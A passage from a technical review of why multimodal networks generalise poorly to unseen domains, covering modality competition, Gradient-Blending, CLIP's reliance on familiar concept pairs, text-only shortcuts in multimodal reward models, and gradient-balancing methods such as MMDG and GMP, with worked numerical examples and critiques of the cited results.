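Their explanation is that modalities overfit at different rates, so no single training schedule suits all of them. Let $G$ be the fall in validation loss between two checkpoints, and $O$ the growth of the gap between validation and training loss. The overfitting-to-generalisation ratio is

$$\text{OGR} = \left|\frac{O}{G}\right| .$$

If the training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.4 and the validation loss from 2.2 to 1.9, then $G = 0.3$, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5, and the ratio is 1. Half of what the network learned in that time applies only to the training set.

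Gradient-Blending, the method they built on this, gives each encoder a classifier of its own in addition to the fused one. Starting from a checkpoint, it trains each of these branches separately for a few epochs and measures $G_i$ and $O_i$ on held-out training data. It then trains the whole network on a weighted sum of the losses, with weights

$$w_i \propto \frac{G_i}{O_i^2}.$$

A video branch with $G = 0.3$ and $O = 0.1$ would get 24 times the weight of an audio branch with $G = 0.2$ and $O = 0.4$. On Kinetics, the weights were 0.630 for video, 0.014 for audio and 0.356 for the fused classifier. These weights raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for video alone. Recomputing the weights during training raised it to 75.8%.

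Wang, Tran and Feiszli also entered the method in a larger EPIC-Kitchens competition with separate test sets for familiar and unfamiliar kitchens. It beat their video-only network by 2.7 points in familiar kitchens and 1.5 points in unfamiliar ones, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding audio from that of the training method. Still, the method, which balances learning rates, helped at least as much without a change of kitchen as with one, while MER-DG helped the fused model only with a change.

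Fused accuracy can rise without the encoders recovering. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* tests encoders by linear probing, which freezes them and trains a linear classifier on their features. On VGG-Sound, a collection of clips labelled by sound, a picture encoder reached 23.17% after training alone, 15.56% after joint training with audio and 17.69% after Gradient-Blending. On the action dataset UCF101, an optical-flow encoder reached 74.99% alone, 48.08% after joint training with video and 44.49% after Gradient-Blending. These drops are far larger than those in the kitchens, and they occurred without domain shift. The paper attributes them to easily learned features, which can bring the training error to zero and leave no error to drive the learning of harder ones.

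### A theorem about modality competition

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Modality Competition* that this can happen in a simplified network. The data have $K$ classes and two modalities, and each class has its own direction in each modality. Most examples have a strong signal along their class's direction. In a small share $\mu_m$ of examples, the signal in modality $m$ is too weak for correct classification. Each encoder has one layer with random initial weights, and a fixed classifier adds the two encoders' outputs.

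A network trained on modality $m$ alone reaches a training error of zero and a test error of about $\mu_m$. The jointly trained network also reaches a training error of zero, but for each class, only one of its encoders learns the direction. Its test error is approximately

$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2, \qquad p_1 + p_2 \approx 1,$$

where $p_m$ is the chance that modality $m$ wins. For example, if $\mu_1$ is 2%, $\mu_2$ is 6% and the first modality wins 70% of the time, the fused error is 3.2%, which is worse than the first modality alone. A network that had learned both modalities properly could have done much better than either, because an example with a weak picture usually has a clear sound.

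The winner is the modality that happens to start with a small lead. Early in training, an encoder's alignment with a class's direction grows at a rate proportional to a power, two or higher, of its current value. If the rate equals the square and two encoders start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second is still at about 0.1 when the first reaches 1. By then the network classifies most training examples correctly, so the gradient is too small for the slower encoder to catch up. A stronger signal makes a modality more likely to win but never guarantees it.

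The formal guarantee about the losing encoder is weaker than the paper's description of it. Huang, Lin and colleagues prove that its error, tested alone, is at least $1/K$, and they call this almost random guessing. But random guessing among $K$ classes has an error of $1 - 1/K$. With 100 classes, that is 99%, while the guaranteed error is only at least 1%. This is still much more than the tiny error they prove for an encoder trained alone.

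The theorem also doesn't cover the kitchen networks, which have deep encoders and start from pre-trained weights. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) builds on the same theory to argue that training each encoder alone first can prevent competition. If so, pre-training should have partly protected the kitchen encoders, though it used different data. However, the two-stage training that Wang, Tran and Feiszli tried on Kinetics did not help.

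Differences in difficulty between modalities may matter more than starting weights. *SiMO* (2026) reports an object detector for camera and LiDAR (laser range) data that did worse after joint training than LiDAR alone. It attributes this to the LiDAR encoder learning faster and dominating, because a network can read three-dimensional shape directly from LiDAR points but has to infer it from a picture. Work on unseen domains often assumes something similar. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Representation Flattening for Multi-modal Domain Generalization*, name competition between modalities as one of two main obstacles, and Wang, Cheng and colleagues blame unequal learning speeds. Huang, Xia and colleagues explain their weaker kitchen encoders the same way.

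### Weighing the two explanations

Yarici and AlRegib's accuracies in source and target kitchens allow a closer comparison. "Detached" means that an encoder comes from the jointly trained network.

| Model | Source | Target | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, trained alone | 76.45% | 59.46% | 16.99 |
| Video, detached | 73.28% | 56.53% | 16.75 |
| Video, detached, with MER-DG | 75.92% | 58.61% | 17.31 |
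| Audio, trained alone | 55.37% | 44.17% | 11.20 |
| Audio, detached | 52.49% | 42.32% | 10.17 |
| Audio, detached, with MER-DG | 54.97% | 43.71% | 11.26 |
| Fused | 77.21% | 59.09% | 18.12 |
| Fused, with MER-DG | 76.88% | 62.82% | 14.06 |

Joint training lowers the video encoder's score by 3.17 points in the source kitchens and 2.93 in the target, and the audio encoder's by 2.88 and 1.85. Both encoders therefore drop slightly less from source to target than encoders trained alone, as one would expect if they had simply learned less. If they had exchanged features that work in both domains for features that work only in the source kitchens, they should have lost less in the source than in the target.

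Fusion Overfitting could still be right in a narrower form despite this result. If a feature is useful only alongside a partner from the other modality, like the two bits whose exclusive-or predicted the label, a detached encoder can't use it in any kitchen, so the encoder would lose accuracy in both source and target. The encoders' accuracies then can't distinguish the two explanations, and the evidence for kitchen-specific cues has to come from the fused model.

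The results there do point to such cues. MER-DG improves both detached encoders by about 2.5 points in the source kitchens, but the fused model gets no better there. The benefit of fusion, which is the fused model's lead over its own video encoder, falls from 3.93 to 0.96 points in the source and rises from 2.56 to 4.21 points in the target. The ordinarily trained model seems to have relied on combinations of picture and sound that worked mainly in the source kitchens, and MER-DG seems to have replaced them with something that transfers better.

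Competition can explain part of this pattern. Two undertrained encoders that have each learned different actions complement each other well, so fusion helps them a lot. Once both have learned most of the actions, fusion adds less. This would explain the smaller benefit in the source, but it would also imply a smaller benefit in the target. Explaining the rise in the target requires the further assumption that a second good encoder matters more when a new kitchen makes the first unreliable. This assumption is plausible and does not involve spurious correlation.

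The results with a single source domain are hard to explain with Fusion Overfitting. With all three modalities, MER-DG, the proposed remedy, gained 1.82 points with one source kitchen and 3.83 with two. On HAC, the gains were 1.87 and 4.42 points. Fusion Overfitting predicts the opposite pattern, because a model trained in only one kitchen should overfit more to coincidences specific to that kitchen, and MER-DG should therefore help it more.

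Undertraining is therefore the simpler explanation for the weaker encoders, while the fused model probably relies to some extent on kitchen-specific combinations. Both causes could easily be present, and measuring accuracy in a new kitchen isn't enough to separate them, because the pictures, the sounds and the relation between them all change together.

### Changing only the pairing

A better experiment would change the relation and leave the rest alone. Take the test clips from one kitchen and combine the video of each clip with the audio of another clip of the same action. For action $y$ in kitchen $e$, this replaces

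$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid y, e) \quad\text{with}\quad P(x_1 \mid y, e)\,P(x_2 \mid y, e).$$

Each encoder receives the same inputs as before. The only change is that a given knife stroke is no longer paired with its own sound. EPIC-Kitchens has an average of about 420 clips for each action in each kitchen, so most clips would have many possible partners.

If the fused model relies on coincidences specific to the source kitchens, re-pairing should lower its accuracy there, and MER-DG should make that drop smaller. Accuracy should change little in the target kitchen, where the coincidences already no longer held. Undertrained encoders give no reason to expect any of this. A drop in both source and target would suggest a lasting joint cue, such as the physical link between a stroke and its sound. Accuracy would change somewhat even without joint cues, because a clip that is hard to see may also be hard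 to hear, and re-pairing separates the two difficulties. Repeating the test with the averaged predictions of separately trained video and audio networks would measure this effect, since such an ensemble can't have learned a joint cue.

Re-pairing clips during training would test the encoders themselves. The network could no longer learn from the match between individual pictures and sounds, but its encoders would still compete. If they were still about three points worse than separately trained encoders, competition would be the likely cause. If the gap disappeared, that would strongly support Fusion Overfitting. However, re-pairing also creates many new training examples, and one would have to rule out that these had helped.

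*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* compares averaged predictions with a joint classifier trained on top of frozen encoders. The encoders are trained separately, so they cannot suffer from competition between modalities. However, the comparison involves no domain shift, and the classifier is linear, so it could not represent an exclusive-or. If the classifier had a hidden layer and the test used an unseen kitchen, a larger drop in performance for the joint classifier than for the average would mean that fusion itself had picked up cues from the source kitchens.

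## Evidence from large vision-language models

The fused networks in the kitchen experiments learn eight actions from a few thousand clips. Large vision-language models learn from millions of pictures with text, and can attempt tasks they were not specifically trained for. If extra modalities made models generalise worse as a rule, the effect should appear in these models too. Researchers have found that they rely on spurious cues, do worse when either the images or the text shift, and sometimes reason worse when given the same fact in a second form. But hardly any studies compare a multimodal model with a unimodal one trained on the same data, so there is little direct evidence of a target deficit or an extra drop.

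Several of the studies use CLIP or LLaVA. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's features with those of captions such as "a photo of a broom" and picks the closest match. LLaVA passes the features from a CLIP image encoder to a large language model, which learns to answer questions about pictures.

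### Which domains are new to a model trained on the web

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, tested 15 models, without further training, on 20 datasets. On PACS, a standard domain generalisation dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, GPT-4 scored 98.0%, close to the 99.0% of the best specialised method. On nine medical and molecular datasets, it averaged 42.6%, compared with 38.3% for guessing and 79.9% for the best specialised methods.

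Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training data of the large models already included domains like those in PACS. Sketches are a new domain for a network trained only on photographs, paintings and cartoons, but probably not for GPT-4. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect familiarity with the domain rather than good generalisation.

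The failures on medical and molecular images don't seem to come from the image encoders. A linear classifier trained on their frozen features did far better than the full models. Explaining the field and the categories in the prompt rarely helped, and it lowered GPT-4's average by 22.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack a reliable link between visual features and category names. However, the linear classifier learned from labelled examples of the target task, so its lead doesn't show a unimodal model generalising better than a multimodal one.

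The best-known models in this test, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3, are now several generations old, so their scores on medical images do not indicate what current models can do.

### Rare pairs of concepts

In *Worse Together*, Qu and Xie ask whether a model recognises a common object less well when the object appears next to something unusual. They avoid the problem of unknown training data by studying CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures. Another version of the work, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), has the same main results.

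Counting how often two words share a caption would not answer this, because rare pairs often consist of rare words. Qu and Xie use pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead:

$$\text{PMI}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)} .$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of captions that contain the word $c$, and $p(c_1,c_2)$ is the share that contain both words. If 1,000 of a million captions contain "broom" and 2,000 contain "witch", we would expect two captions to contain both if the words occurred independently. If 200 do, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is about 4.6 with natural logarithms. PMI is zero when the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and negative when they do so less often.

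For their main test, Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs, each combining a category from the image dataset ImageNet with another concept. One model generated a caption for each pair, another generated a picture from the caption, and CLIP classified the picture into an ImageNet category. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. The gap was only slightly smaller for larger CLIP models, falling from 14.8 points for the smallest of four models to 13.4 for the largest.

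The correlation of 0.97 must describe averages over groups of pictures with similar PMI, since CLIP gets each single picture either right or wrong. Across single pictures, a gap of 14 points would probably give a correlation below 0.1. PMI therefore predicts average accuracy very well, but it is a poor guide to whether CLIP will recognise the object in a particular picture.

The image generator could also have caused part of the gap, because it too learned from existing pictures and may draw unusual pairs badly. In a second test, Qu and Xie reduced this risk by pasting small generated pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs, one per photograph, so the generator never had to draw a pair. The gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75.

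Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs edited in this way reduced the gap from 10 points to 1 on new edited photographs. But on the fully generated pictures, the correlation was about as strong as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. CLIP may have learned to ignore pasted objects rather than to recognise objects in unfamiliar combinations. *Worse Together* nevertheless calls fine-tuning on a broad range of PMI values a promising strategy in its abstract.

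LLaVA has the same weakness. Qu and Xie averaged the PMI over all pairs of words in each question and its answer, and compared this average with LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures in general, and TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures.

| Questions | CLIP encoder trained by | Correlation | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | LAION-400M | 0.70 | 15 |
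| VQAv2, open-ended | LAION-400M | 0.62 | 15 |
| VQAv2, yes or no | LAION-400M | 0.80 | 4 |
| TextVQA | OpenAI's data | 0.76 | 10 |
| VQAv2, open-ended | OpenAI's data | 0.73 | 13 |

OpenAI's data are not public, so the PMI values in the last two rows also come from LAION-400M. The similar results suggest that the same pairs tend to be common or rare across large web collections. But nobody controlled the content of these questions, and those with unusual word combinations may be harder for other reasons.

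Qu and Xie also report that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" when the concepts in a question often occur together, whatever the picture contains. Their evidence comes from questions whose correct answer is "yes". A model that was better at recognising familiar pairs would also answer "yes" to more of these questions. To show a bias, they would also need to find that LLaVA wrongly answers "yes" more often for familiar pairs when the correct answer is "no".

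These results all concern pairs of concepts, not pairs of modalities. In the CLIP tests, both concepts are in the picture, so an image-only classifier could have the same weakness, like the network that fails to recognise a cow on a beach. The results show that models trained on hundreds of millions of examples still depend on familiar combinations, but they don't show that learning from text made this dependence worse.

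### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that model or to choose among its answers. A multimodal reward model takes a picture, a question and an answer as input. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on each of three datasets separately and tested every model on all three. Each test example has two answers, and the model must score the better one higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

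The datasets differ in how their makers decided which answer was better. VLFeedback uses the judgements of GPT-4V. POVID takes standard answers and inserts false details to create the worse ones. In RLHF-V, people corrected the mistakes in a model's answers. Li and colleagues started from InternVL2-8B, an existing vision-language model, and got these accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
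|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The average is 91.4% on the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the others. The size of VLFeedback doesn't explain why it transfers best. A model trained on only 3,000 of its 79,000 instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the full set.

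Li and colleagues then trained text-only models from the same starting weights on the same data without the pictures. On the datasets they were trained on, the text-only models were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than the multimodal models. The text alone was therefore almost enough to identify the preferred answer, even though the questions are about pictures. In POVID, for example, the inserted details often have nothing to do with the question, so a model can reject an answer because its details are irrelevant, without checking whether they are true.

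Answer length is another cue, and whether longer answers tend to be better depends on the dataset. The better answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training examples and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Always choosing the shorter answer would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time in POVID but only about one-third of the time in RLHF-V. Length can't be the only shortcut, though, because the text-only models stayed accurate on test sets balanced for length.

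These spurious cues lie within the text rather than in its relation to the picture, so a text-only model can learn them just as well. The text-only models also transferred poorly to the other datasets.

To measure how much the multimodal models relied on such cues, Li and colleagues split the examples in each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model got them right. The multimodal models were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the examples it got right than on the rest. Some of this gap would occur without shortcuts, because two models with the same starting weights and training data tend to get the same examples wrong. Repeating the test with a second multimodal model in place of the text-only one would show how much of the gap this explains.

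Their remedy trains both models together. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the multimodal model's loss on an example and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the text-only model's, the multimodal model trains on the weighted loss

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}\;\mathcal{L} .$$

An example with $\mathcal{L}_t = 2$ and $\mathcal{L} = 0.5$ gets a weight of 0.8, while one with $\mathcal{L}_t = 0.1$ and $\mathcal{L} = 0.4$ gets 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the text alone doesn't determine the answer. After training, the developer discards the text-only model.

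This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of InternVL2 gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar datasets. The method also helped when a reward model picked the best of 64 answers by InternVL2. Using the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V to pick answers lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, from 43.4 to 39.9, while using the improved model raised it to 44.5.

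The ordinary models seem to have failed because they made too little use of the picture. Performance improved when the picture counted for more, which is close to the opposite of an extra modality doing harm.

### Shift in the picture, the text or both

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang et al., 2025) tested four LLaVA models under 61 shifts, changing the pictures and questions separately and then together. Thirty-four shifts were artificial, with blur or frost effects on the pictures and typing errors or replaced words in the questions. The other 27 combined less familiar pictures with translations of the questions into six languages. Models were scored by how often GPT-4 judged their answers better than a reference answer.

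Larger shifts lowered this win rate more, and shifting both inputs lowered it more than shifting either one alone. This is consistent with shifts adding up across modalities. But a text-only language model would presumably also do worse on a translated question, and Oh and colleagues tested no unimodal model, so their results can't show whether the multimodal models' performance dropped more than a unimodal model's would.

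They also derive a bound on the loss of performance. They measure performance by the information that the model's answers share with the inputs, minus the information that the reference answers share with them. In the simple version of the theorem, this measure falls from source to target by at most

$$\hat H\left(\sqrt{D_{\text{JS}}(P_v, Q_v)} + \sqrt{D_{\text{JS}}(P_t, Q_t)}\right) + 8\,\Delta^{1/4},$$

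where $P$ and $Q$ are the source and target distributions of the pictures ($v$) and the text ($t$). The factor $\hat H$ measures how varied the answers can be, and $\Delta$ how far the overall distribution of the model's answers is from that of the reference answers. The square roots avoid the error in Lin and colleagues' bound for face anti-spoofing.

The simple version has a different problem. It assumes that the distribution of pictures for a given text is the same in both domains. If the texts don't change either, then

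$$Q(x_v) = \sum_{x_t} P(x_v \mid x_t)\,P(x_t) = P(x_v),$$

so the pictures can't change. The theorem thus excludes the plainest visual shift, blurred pictures with the same questions, although Oh and colleagues present that as a special case. Their general version allows it by adding terms for changes in the relation between picture and text and in the right answer for a given input.

The experiments test the simple formula by comparing its value with the measured loss of performance. The two have a correlation of 0.75 under artificial shifts and 0.57 under natural ones. This correlation is useful, but it doesn't confirm the theorem, because many of these shifts violate its assumptions. Oh and colleagues leave shifts driven by spurious correlation for future work, including cases where only the relation between picture and text changes.

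A shift in one input can also mislead a model through the weights it gives to its inputs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift*, study models that average the scores of a visual branch and a textual branch, with weight $\alpha$ on the visual one. Suppose the textual branch prefers the right class by 2 and the visual branch prefers a wrong one by 3. The fused prediction is then wrong whenever

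$$\alpha > \frac{2}{2+3} = 0.4 .$$

When its branches are weighted equally, the fused model fails on an example that the text branch alone gets right. The danger is greatest when a degraded branch remains confident. In that case, adjusting the model on unlabelled test data to make its predictions more confident can strengthen the wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues adjust only the fusion module, based on signs that one branch has drifted from its recent behaviour or conflicts with the other. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 8.54 points, to 66.51%, when the text shifted, and by 4.59 points, to 26.27%, when both inputs shifted. How the branches are weighted clearly matters, but the gains alone don't show that either branch would have done better without the other.

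### Adding inputs to the same model

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly what each modality contributed. They gave simple logic puzzles to four open models, which were versions of Baichuan, Qwen, MiniCPM and Phi-4 from 2025 or earlier, and asked them to choose the conclusion from four options. One puzzle, for example, combined the fact "Bob is curious" with the rule that curious people are purple. The rules were always in text, while a fact could appear as text, synthetic speech or a diagram. The table gives the models' average accuracies on 1,000 puzzles per condition.

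| Arrangement of the facts | Text only | All three modalities | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact in each modality | 96.4% | 90.7% | −5.7 |
| A different sufficient fact in each | 97.0% | 98.7% | +1.7 |
| A chain of facts, with the last one in text | 96.0% | 83.2% | −12.8 |
| One useful fact in one modality, distractors in the others | 94.5% | 70.3% | −24.2 |
| Three necessary facts, one in each | 94.6% | 52.0% | −42.6 |

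The largest losses in the table don't come from adding a modality. In the last two rows, the text-only condition gives all the facts in text, while the other moves some into speech or a diagram. The row with a chain of facts adds facts as well as inputs, so a fair control would put the whole chain in text.

The cleanest test repeats the same fact in text, speech and a diagram, because a model could keep its text-only accuracy by ignoring the other two. Average accuracy still fell, almost entirely because of two models. Phi-4 lost 12.5 points and Baichuan 11.1, while MiniCPM lost 0.2 and Qwen gained 0.9. An extra input can therefore hurt some large pre-trained models even when it contains nothing false or irrelevant.

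Combining modalities caused difficulty beyond poor reading of speech or diagrams. When the models needed three facts, one from each modality, they averaged 52.0%, compared with 73.2% when all three facts were in diagrams and 82.4% when all three were in speech. When the modalities supported different answers, Baichuan followed the diagram 49.0% of the time and the text only 33.7%, although it reasoned much better from text.

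Asking the model to list all the facts first and then reason from the list helped. So did making Qwen spread its attention more evenly over the inputs in the first four layers of its language model. The same change in later layers had little effect, which suggests that the problem arises early in the fusion.

These experiments do not compare source and target domains. They also test one model with and without certain inputs, so they have the same limits as the tests that withheld audio or infrared images from trained classifiers.

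### The missing unimodal twin

For most vision-language models, the closest unimodal counterpart is the language model they were built from. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, report that vision-language models can outperform their underlying language models on text-only tasks. Learning from images may therefore improve a model even on tasks without images, which is evidence against a general harm from multimodal training. However, because the vision-language model has had additional training, such comparisons need a control, which would be a copy of the language model given the same amount of extra training on text alone.

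The text-only reward models are more closely matched to the multimodal ones, since both start from the same weights and train on the same examples. But those weights come from InternVL2, which was already trained on images, so the text-only models are unimodal only in their last stage of training. Li and colleagues use them to find shortcuts and do not claim that the text-only models transfer better than the multimodal ones.

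One could test directly for a target deficit by training two copies of one language model on the same questions, one with pictures and one without, and then comparing them in a domain known to be absent from all their training data. The test questions would need to be answerable from the text alone, because questions that require the picture would favour the multimodal copy whatever cues it had learned.

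## Experiments that rebalance modalities or mute unreliable ones

Researchers have also tested why fused models fail in new domains by correcting a suspected cause and checking whether accuracy improves. They have tried this with modality competition, which leaves the slower encoders undertrained, and with sensor unreliability, in which a sensor's features become misleading in the new domain and degrade the rest of the network. Either could hurt a fused model without any spurious cross-modal correlation. The fixes raise accuracy in unseen domains, but most change several things at once, so the gains are weaker evidence about the cause than the papers suggest.

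### Muting unreliable patches of an image

Lin and colleagues designed their 2024 face anti-spoofing method, MMDG, to address both unreliable modalities and imbalance between modalities. (MMDG is also a common abbreviation for multimodal domain generalisation as a field.) They argue that depth and infrared images are especially prone to shift between datasets because sensor models differ and some sensors are noisy. During fusion, bad patches in one image can then corrupt the features of the others.

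MMDG has one vision transformer branch per modality, which divides its image into 14 × 14 patches and computes features for each. The pre-trained weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the adapters, small added modules that pass information between branches. To estimate a patch's reliability, the network computes its features several times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time. If the results vary widely, the patch counts as unreliable.

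The adapter uses this variance $u$ when it combines two modalities. To bring colour information into the depth branch, it computes (leaving out a convolution)

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{colour}}K_{\text{depth}}^{\top}\odot e^{-r\,u_{\text{colour}}}}{\sqrt{n}}\right)V_{\text{depth}} .$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned linear projections of the patch features, $n$ is their length, and $r$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. Each colour patch gets a score for every depth patch, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, if there are only two depth patches, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the colour patch is so uncertain that its factor is 0.1, the scores shrink to 0.2 and 0, and the weights become 0.55 and 0.45. The uncertain colour patch then has little effect on how the depth features are weighted, and the depth branch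 receives nearly an average of its own features.

Lin and colleagues expect both depth and infrared to shift, so they let the two affect each other only through the colour branch.

Variance measures instability, though, so it can miss a sensor that is consistently wrong. If a new depth camera makes every face look slightly flatter, all the random variants of the network might produce the same misleading features, and the adapter would mute nothing. Lin and colleagues mention over-confidence as a remaining risk.

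### Slowing the fast modality

The other half of the method, ReGrad, changes the gradients. In a late-fusion network, each encoder receives gradients only through its own modality. MMDG's adapters connect the branches, so they receive gradients from several modalities, and these can point in opposing directions. ReGrad gives priority to the slower modality, which is the one with the higher clustering loss. This loss is lower when a modality's features cluster more tightly around the right centres, with one centre for all live faces and one for each dataset's fakes.

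Let $g_s$ and $g_f$ be the gradients of the slow and the fast modality. ReGrad replaces their sum with

$$g = \begin{cases} g_s + e^{-r\,u_f}\, g_f^{\parallel} & \text{if } g_s\cdot g_f \ge 0,\\[2pt] g_s + e^{-r\,u_f}\, g_f^{\perp} & \text{if } g_s\cdot g_f < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $g_f^{\parallel}$ is the part of $g_f$ along the line of $g_s$, $g_f^{\perp}$ is the part perpendicular to it, and $u_f$ is the average uncertainty of the fast modality.

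Suppose we ignore the uncertainty and set $g_s = (1,0)$. If $g_f = (2,3)$, the ordinary sum is $(3,3)$, while ReGrad gives $(3,0)$ because it keeps only the part of $g_f$ that also serves the slow modality. If $g_f = (-2,3)$, the ordinary sum is $(-1,3)$, which would undo the slow modality's progress, while ReGrad gives $(1,3)$.

### The 2024 ablations and the move to CLIP

In Lin and colleagues' ablations, muting reduced error more than balancing did. With adapters and ReGrad in place but no uncertainty estimates, the average HTER over four unseen datasets was 28.40%. It fell to 26.13% when only ReGrad used the estimates, 22.75% when only the adapters did, and 19.48% when both did. On a plain vision transformer without adapters, ReGrad lowered the HTER only from 31.14% to 30.59%. The paper reports no spread over training runs. It also doesn't explain why the plain transformer's HTER is 35.16%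 in the main comparison, four points higher than in the ablation.

*Reliable and Balanced Transfer Learning for Generalized Multimodal Face Anti-Spoofing* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MMDG++, the successor to MMDG. It keeps ReGrad, revises the adapters and replaces the backbone with CLIP. It also adds learned text prompts that use CLIP's knowledge of language to help place the boundary between live and fake faces. In Lin and colleagues' own comparison for their later paper on error bounds, MMDG++ had an average HTER of 9.98%, about half of MMDG's 19.25%.

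The same comparison includes FLIP, a method for colour images that fine-tunes CLIP by matching faces with text. When extended to three inputs, FLIP reached 16.11%, beating MMDG by about three points without uncertainty-based muting or gradient balancing. Part of the successor's gain therefore probably comes from CLIP.

Withholding sensors at test time gives a closer view of unreliability. The table shows average HTERs.

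| Method | Colour only | Colour, infrared | Colour, depth | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | 36.20% | 40.04% | 36.77% | 35.16% |
| MMDG | 25.26% | 24.89% | 23.39% | 19.25% |
| FLIP | 27.07% | 23.66% | 24.06% | 16.11% |
| MMDG++ | 17.64% | 15.11% | 15.56% | 9.98% |

Adding infrared to colour makes the plain transformer almost four points worse but MMDG slightly better, as one would expect if muting works. But infrared also improves FLIP by more than three points, so whether it does harm in new settings depends on the network. A better starting network may be enough to remove the harm.

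Lin and colleagues' descriptions of the sensors don't settle the matter either, because they conflict. In the 2024 paper they call depth less sensitive to light, but in their later paper on error bounds they call depth and infrared much more vulnerable than colour to changes in lighting and sensors. The 2024 paper does not measure how far each modality's features shift.

### Balancing two objectives at once

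Video and sound allow a more direct test of balancing, because the common balancing methods were designed for networks that process them. In *Balancing Multimodal Domain Generalization via Gradient Modulation and Projection*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) criticise these methods for slowing the training of the modality that classifies best in the source domains, since that modality may not transfer best.

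Li and colleagues train one classifier to predict the action and another, the domain discriminator, to predict which source kitchen the clip came from. The encoders receive the discriminator's gradient with its sign reversed, which pushes them to remove information about the kitchen. Li and colleagues' method, Gradient Modulation Projection (GMP), treats the classification gradient $g_c$ and the domain gradient $g_d$ separately for each modality.

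For classification, GMP compares the average probability that each modality's share of the classifier gives to the correct action. If $\rho^m$ is modality $m$'s average divided by the other's, its classification gradient gets the factor

$$k^m = \begin{cases} 1-\tanh(\alpha\rho^m) & \text{if } \rho^m > 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the averages are 0.6 for video and 0.4 for audio, $\rho$ for video is 1.5, and $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces the video gradient to 36% of its original size. The rule is abrupt, because with the same $\alpha$ even the slightest lead cuts a modality's gradient to about 54%.

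The factor for the domain gradient works the same way, except that a modality counts as ahead when the kitchen is harder to identify from its features. If the discriminator's share for video gives the right kitchen a probability of 0.8 and its share for audio gives 0.5, audio is ahead by a ratio $\sigma$ of 1.6. GMP therefore reduces audio's domain gradient and leaves video's at full strength.

The two gradients of one encoder can also conflict, for instance when a feature that identifies the sink helps both to recognise washing and to recognise the kitchen. When $g_c \cdot g_d < 0$, GMP compares $\rho^m$ with $\sigma^m$ to decide which objective is ahead in that modality. It then removes from the stronger objective's gradient the part that opposes the weaker one. If classification is ahead, the new gradient is

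$$\tilde g_c = g_c - \frac{g_c\cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d ,$$

and $g_d$ stays as it was.

Li and colleagues compared GMP on EPIC-Kitchens with Gradient-Blending and with OGM-GE, another method that slows the dominant modality. These accuracies are averages over five runs, without a measure of spread:

| Training | Source, video branch | Source, fused | Target, video branch | Target, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
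| Video alone | 74.55% | – | 54.98% | – |
| Ordinary joint training | 70.28% | 76.31% | 48.86% | 55.06% |
| OGM-GE | 72.66% | 77.69% | 49.75% | 55.71% |
| Gradient-Blending | 72.31% | 78.03% | 50.03% | 55.49% |
| GMP | 72.69% | 78.05% | 52.33% | 57.36% |

OGM-GE raised the fused model's accuracy by 1.38 points on the source domain but only 0.65 on the target, and Gradient-Blending raised it by 1.72 points on the source but only 0.43 on the target. GMP raised it by 1.74 points on the source and 2.30 on the target. Four other balancing methods changed target accuracy by between −0.18 and +0.33 points.

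The ordinary fused model beats video alone by 1.76 points in the source kitchens but by 0.08 in the target, so its drop under the shift is 1.68 points larger. Yarici and AlRegib's figures gave an extra drop of 1.13 points, so two laboratories have now found the same direction of effect. OGM-GE increases the extra drop to 2.41 points and Gradient-Blending increases it to 2.97, because both methods help mainly in the source kitchens. GMP reduces it to 1.12.

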